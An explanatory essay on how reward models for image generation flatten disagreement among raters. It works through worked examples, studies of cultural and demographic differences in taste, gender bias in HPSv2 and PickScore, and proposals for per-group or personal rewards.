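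When group A makes 80% of the choices, a program that optimises by keeping the highest-scoring image then gives everyone the photographic one, which matches 58% of all choices but only 10% of group B's. Giving each group its own favourite would match 0.8 × 0.70 + 0.2 × 0.90 = 74%. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), a review, calls the general effect "preference collapse", in which stronger optimisation concentrates a model's outputs on a few favourites and amplifies majority views.

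A larger and more representative pool of raters doesn't solve this. Christodoulou and Kuhlmann-Jørgensen (2024), in *Finding the Subjective Truth*, collected over 2 million votes on generated images and argue that the risk of bias is greatly reduced because their raters reflect the world population. Such a pool protects against bias from who happens to be recruited. But if 80% of the world belonged to group A, a perfectly representative one would still produce a gap of 0.32, and the miniature would lose everywhere.

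### What a single reward learns from mixed raters

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a choice but that the reward model doesn't receive, such as who the rater is. It proves that a Bradley-Terry reward fitted to such choices ranks the options by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each image by its average chance of being chosen over the alternatives.

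The majority's favourite wins when there are only two images, but it can lose when there are three. Suppose 60% of raters rank a photographic image first, a fine miniature second and a clumsy copy of the miniature last. The other 40% rank the fine miniature first, the clumsy copy second and the photographic image last.

| Image | Chosen over the photographic image | Chosen over the fine miniature | Chosen over the clumsy copy | Average |
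|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographic image | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Fine miniature | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Clumsy copy | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The fine miniature gets the highest reward, although most raters prefer the photographic image. If the developer left the clumsy copy out of the comparisons, the photographic image would get the highest reward. The reward therefore depends on which images the developer includes as well as on who rates them.

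The proof assumes that data is unlimited, that all pairs are compared equally often, and that the reward can give any image any score. A sum of 20 criteria can't meet the last condition, so AutoRubric-T2I would follow the Borda count only roughly.

Raters' choices also don't show how much each rater cares. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot for college applicants that learns whether users want to hear about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. If most users have high incomes and find the information slightly annoying, the chatbot learns to leave it out, even though the students who need it would gain far more than the others would lose. They prove that no method can always work out from comparisons alone how options rank by average benefit, however many comparisons it has.

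The reward does rank options by average benefit in one case, when disagreement amounts to the same random noise on every option. Disagreement about art styles is unlikely to be that uniform, since people who disagree about miniatures may well agree about mangled hands. It also isn't obvious that strong feelings should count for more. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

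### How far raters differ

Real raters differ by degree rather than falling neatly into two groups. Higashi (2026), in *The shape of individual differences in judgment*, estimated personal weights from existing collections of ratings. Among 553 people who had rated artworks, the main difference was how much they favoured figurative or abstract art. The 28% who leaned the opposite way from the population as a whole were one end of a continuous spread. For faces, people differed in how much weight they gave to shared qualities, but hardly anyone valued the opposite of what others valued.

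The spread also depended on who did the rating. When 129 university students in Japan and China rated 2,345 of the same artworks, adjusting the weights to each person raised the correlation between predicted and actual ratings by only 0.028, compared with 0.123 for the other raters. Higashi points out that age, recruitment or the rating scale could also explain the difference, so it doesn't establish that East Asian students have more uniform taste. *XPASS-Vis* (2026), which introduced the students' ratings, warns that they may not generalise to other populations.

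*Visual and Auditory Aesthetic Preferences Across Cultures* (2025) reports 401,403 judgements of simple images and sounds by 4,835 people in ten countries. People in every country tended to prefer symmetrical shapes, while taste in melodies varied most between cultures. Agreement about plain shapes is weak evidence of agreement about whole pictures, because these combine many learned conventions.

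The most careful comparison of demographic groups looks at how they judge harm, which several image rewards also score. For *Whose View of Safety?*, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) recruited 637 raters from 30 combinations of age, gender and ethnicity to judge 1,000 generated images with their prompts. Agreement was only 0.24, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, partly because the researchers had favoured images that divided earlier raters.

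Differences between the groups were real but small. When rating harm to themselves, a Black rater had a 57% chance of giving a higher score than a White rater, and a woman had a 55% chance of giving a higher score than a man, where 50% would mean no difference. Ethnicity or gender alone is therefore a poor predictor of a rater's judgement.

### Who appears in the preferred images

HPD v2 and Pick-a-Pic contain little information about their raters, but the raters' choices show whom they preferred to see. *From Preferences to Prejudice* (Cai, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) used vision-language models to label the gender and ethnicity of the people in both datasets, then examined pairs with a man in one image and a woman in the other, both doing the same thing, such as baking or driving. Raters for HPD v2 preferred men for 18 of 26 activities. Pick-a-Pic's users preferred women for 11 of 18, but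 chance alone would produce a result at least that favorable to women about a quarter of the time.

The contrast is clearer in the reward models. Cai and colleagues scored generated images of men and women against prompts that said only "person". HPSv2 scored men 0.60 standard deviations higher, while PickScore scored women 0.12 higher. CLIP, the model both were trained from, scored women 0.07 higher. Training on the human choices behind HPSv2 had introduced a strong preference for men, while training on those behind PickScore had left CLIP's mild preference for women roughly unchanged.

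They then tuned the same video generator with each reward and counted the men and women in its videos. The prompts named an ethnicity but no gender.

| Reward used in tuning | Share of people shown as men |
|---|---|
| None | 90% |
| HPSv2 | 96% |
| HPSv2.1 | 61% |
| PickScore | 69% |

PickScore's mild preference lowered the share of men by 21 percentage points. Cai and colleagues also trained two rewards on the same pairs of images, labelling the man as the winner for one and the woman for the other. Tuning with the first reward produced 98% men, and tuning with the second produced 65%. The direction of even a slight preference can therefore determine what every user sees.

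Cai and colleagues' conclusion about race is less convincing. White people account for 43% of the preferences in HPD v2 and 40% in Pick-a-Pic, which they call a strong preference. But if generators mostly drew White people, raters with no racial preference would still pick many images of White people. In the study's test of reward models, HPSv2 favoured White people slightly less than CLIP did.

### How disagreement comes to look like noise

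The Bradley-Terry formula treats the 42% of choices that went to the miniature as random deviations from a shared ranking, and developers tend to treat them the same way.

AutoRubric-T2I draws each misranked pair at most four times. In the early rounds, Kao and colleagues favour pairs that the current criteria rank wrongly by a wide margin. If those criteria fit group A, the pairs in which group B chose a miniature will often be among them, and could reach the limit quickly. Each draw gives Gemini a chance to write a criterion for what group B likes, but whether that criterion is kept depends on a fit dominated by group A's choices.

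Filtering for agreement has a larger effect. To clean its data, *DyCoRM* (Qian, Jia and colleagues, 2026) keeps a label only if more than 70% of annotators agree on it, or 80% for its benchmark. Suppose five raters from the mixed pool judge each pair, so that a label needs at least four votes. If each rater has a 58% chance of picking the photographic image, that image wins the label in 30% of pairs, the miniature wins it in 10%, and the other 60% are dropped. The photographic image then wins 75% of the remaining pairs, and the fitted gap in the majority's favor more than triples, from 0.32 to 1.08.

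Some disagreement is noise. In Maerten, Verwiebe and colleagues' *Personalizing Text-to-Image Generation to Individual Taste* (2026), a model of individual taste predicted 66% of people's preferences between two images, but nearly 80% once the researchers ignored pairs that a person had rated almost equally. Repeated judgements from the same person would help separate such close calls from firm minority tastes. But *Agreement Is Not Fidelity* (2026) notes that votes from Rapidata, the platform that Christodoulou and Kuhlmann-Jørgensen used, carry no voter identifier, and that about half include neither country nor language. Developers therefore can't link the votes to individual people.

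Even when a dataset records disagreement, training can discard it. *The urban right to AI* (2026) describes a project in which people judged images of public space on criteria their community had defined, and could vote neutral. The training method accepts only one winner per pair, so the project had to reduce several judgements to a single label. The paper suggests that neutral votes may be a reason to deliberate further or revise the criteria.

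### Separate weights for each group

With weighted criteria, the remedy that takes the least computing time is to keep the same criteria and fit separate weights to each group's choices. In the example, this would give a gap of 0.85 for group A and −2.20 for group B. Higashi's results suggest that different groups can share much of the underlying description of the images. A model trained on the Japanese and Chinese students' ratings still improved predictions for the other art raters by 0.085 once it had adjusted to each person.

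AutoRubric-T2I allows only positive weights, however. That works for faces, where people differ mainly in how much each criterion matters to them, but modeling someone who prefers abstract art requires a weight with the opposite sign or a separate criterion that rewards abstraction. Changing only the sizes of the weights raised the correlation for artworks from 0.432 to 0.554, and also allowing their signs to change raised it to 0.575. The extra gain was modest on average but largest for the people whose taste was most opposed to the majority's.

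A harder problem is deciding which weights to use for a given person. Suppose everyone in the example has a fixed taste, and 80% of people belong to group A. Then 24% of all people are in group A and prefer the miniature, while 18% are in group B and prefer it. Most people who prefer the miniature would belong to the group that supposedly prefers photographs, and a program that chose weights by nationality would give them the wrong image.

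Grouping raters by nationality can also hide disagreement within a country. *Back to the Communities* (2025) describes a South Korean group in which only the youngest participant found several images demeaning, partly because of how they depicted double eyelids. Nayak and colleagues found differences by age and gender within countries. In Higashi's analysis of artworks, raters' personal weights had almost no relation to their age or sex.

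The risk of stereotyping grows when a model stands in for the raters. *Agreement Is Not Fidelity* audits vision-language models that judge images in assigned roles, such as "a person from India who speaks English". *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that a model given such a label may rely on stereotypes instead of observed preferences. Nationality is more useful for checking that a dataset includes people from many places than for guessing what one of them will like.

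By the earlier estimate, estimating one weight precisely enough to be useful takes about 20,000 pairs per group, and real raters have to be paid to judge them. Rastogi and colleagues paid each rater $22.50 to judge about 50 images, or about 45 cents an image. At that rate, 20,000 choices would cost $9,000, and covering all 30 of their groups would cost $270,000. The true figure may be lower, because choosing between two pictures is quicker than assessing harm. A large developer can afford this, but most outside auditors can't.

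### Criteria that depend on the prompt

DyCoRM, a model by Qian and colleagues, first writes criteria suited to the prompt and the two images, such as readable text for a poster or facial expression for a story illustration. It then predicts which image people would prefer under those criteria, but does not output a weight for each one.

To create DyCoRM's training data, one annotator proposed five criteria for comparing a pair of images, and others revised the list until three in a row accepted it. This produced 94,572 criteria for 23,378 pairs, but cost substantially more than collecting overall preferences alone. On the researchers' own benchmark, DyCoRM predicted 79% of overall preferences, compared with 73% for HPSv3. When the test specified a single criterion, DyCoRM predicted 70% of preferences and HPSv3 51%, though HPSv3 wasn't designed to take a criterion as input. On four older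 datasets, the two models were almost equally accurate.

DyCoRM helps when a single set of weights is wrong for some kinds of prompt, but not when two people disagree about the same prompt. It receives no information about the rater, so its output for the miniature is the same for groups A and B. The revision process may also remove a criterion that only one annotator understands.

Its image-selection tool can avoid this by letting users supply their own criteria. Someone who wants flat perspective and opaque colour can ask for them, and nobody has to guess that person's taste from their nationality. But this works only if users can describe what they like.

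### A reward for one person

Personal rewards are learned from a user's choices or ratings instead. One person provides too little data to estimate the weights reliably from scratch. With 20 pairs and a spread of 0.20, the earlier formula gives each weight a standard error of about 2.2, which is larger than any weight in AutoRubric-T2I's tables. A practical method has to use data from other people as well.

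Maerten and colleagues collected about 70,000 ratings of 5,077 generated images, with 15 people rating each image. Their model receives the image, the prompt, a demographic profile and a learned description of the user. For a new user, it uses 15 images that person has rated to find known users with similar taste, then blends their descriptions. It correctly predicted 66.3% of new users' preferences, compared with 64.3% for HPSv3.

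The improvement is easier to judge on pairs that divide people. If two users disagree about a pair, a single reward is right for exactly one of them, so it scores 50%. The personal model scored 61.4% for users in its training data and 55.2% for new users. It does distinguish tastes, but for a new user it would still often choose the image that someone else preferred.

The researchers also used the model to improve prompts for six known users, and collected 7,650 comparisons of the resulting images. The ratings use the Elo scale.

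| Images | Rating |
|---|---|
| Optimised for the viewer | 1065 |
| Optimised for another user | 1038 |
| Not optimised | 1016 |
| Optimised with HPSv3 | 959 |

By the Elo formula, people would choose an image optimised for them over one optimised for somebody else 54% of the time. They would choose the image optimised for somebody else over the HPSv3 image 61% of the time. Most of the benefit therefore came from something these users shared, such as a dislike of the oversaturated look that HPSv3 encouraged.

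Demographic profiles reintroduce stereotypes. When Maerten and colleagues optimised images for an average younger user, the colours became more saturated. They conclude that treating high saturation as a universal sign of quality reflects a bias towards dominant groups of annotators. That is plausible, but their evidence is a model's output for an averaged profile, which doesn't establish that younger people would choose those images.

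*Personalize at Test Time* comes closer to weighted criteria by fitting personal weights to several existing reward scores. With limited feedback, it predicted about 90% of the remaining choices. However, the researchers had generated those choices from a weighted sum of the same scores, so the test shows that the method can recover such weights when they exist. If every reward scores miniatures low, no positive weighting of those rewards will satisfy someone who loves miniatures.

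### Reporting more than one score

A developer who can't give every user a separate reward can at least report where people disagree. In the example, the report would list 0.85 and −2.20 next to the pooled 0.32, along with each group's share of the raters. The two group numbers could also lead to a different decision. Group B loses 2.20 if the photographic image is chosen, and group A loses 0.85 if the miniature is chosen, so a rule that minimises the largest loss would pick the miniature. This rule assumes that people who choose more consistently feel more strongly, which may not be true.

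When nobody recorded who the raters were, Siththaranjan and colleagues propose learning a range of scores for each option instead of a single number. They tested this on chatbot answers that some raters had judged for helpfulness and others for harmlessness, without labelling which was which for the model. The answers themselves accounted for 0.89 of the variation in scores in the helpfulness data and 0.77 in the harmlessness data, but 0.53 when the two were combined. An auditor who saw a similar drop for images of miniatures would learn that the raters were split, but not who was on which side.

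They also used the range to make cautious choices, scoring each answer near the bottom of its range. In one version, this cut how often the reward scored a harmful answer above a safe one from 25% to 13%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell from 68% to 66%. Caution makes sense when judging harm but could be damaging when judging art. A cautious reward would penalise styles that divide raters, quite possibly including miniatures and abstract painting, and favour pictures that offend nobody.

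A program that shows several images for each prompt doesn't need to pick a single winner. It could show the two best photographic images and the two best miniatures, so that people with either taste would find something they like. It would have to fix the number of images from each style and rank each style separately, because ranking all the candidates by the pooled reward could fill all four places with photographic images.
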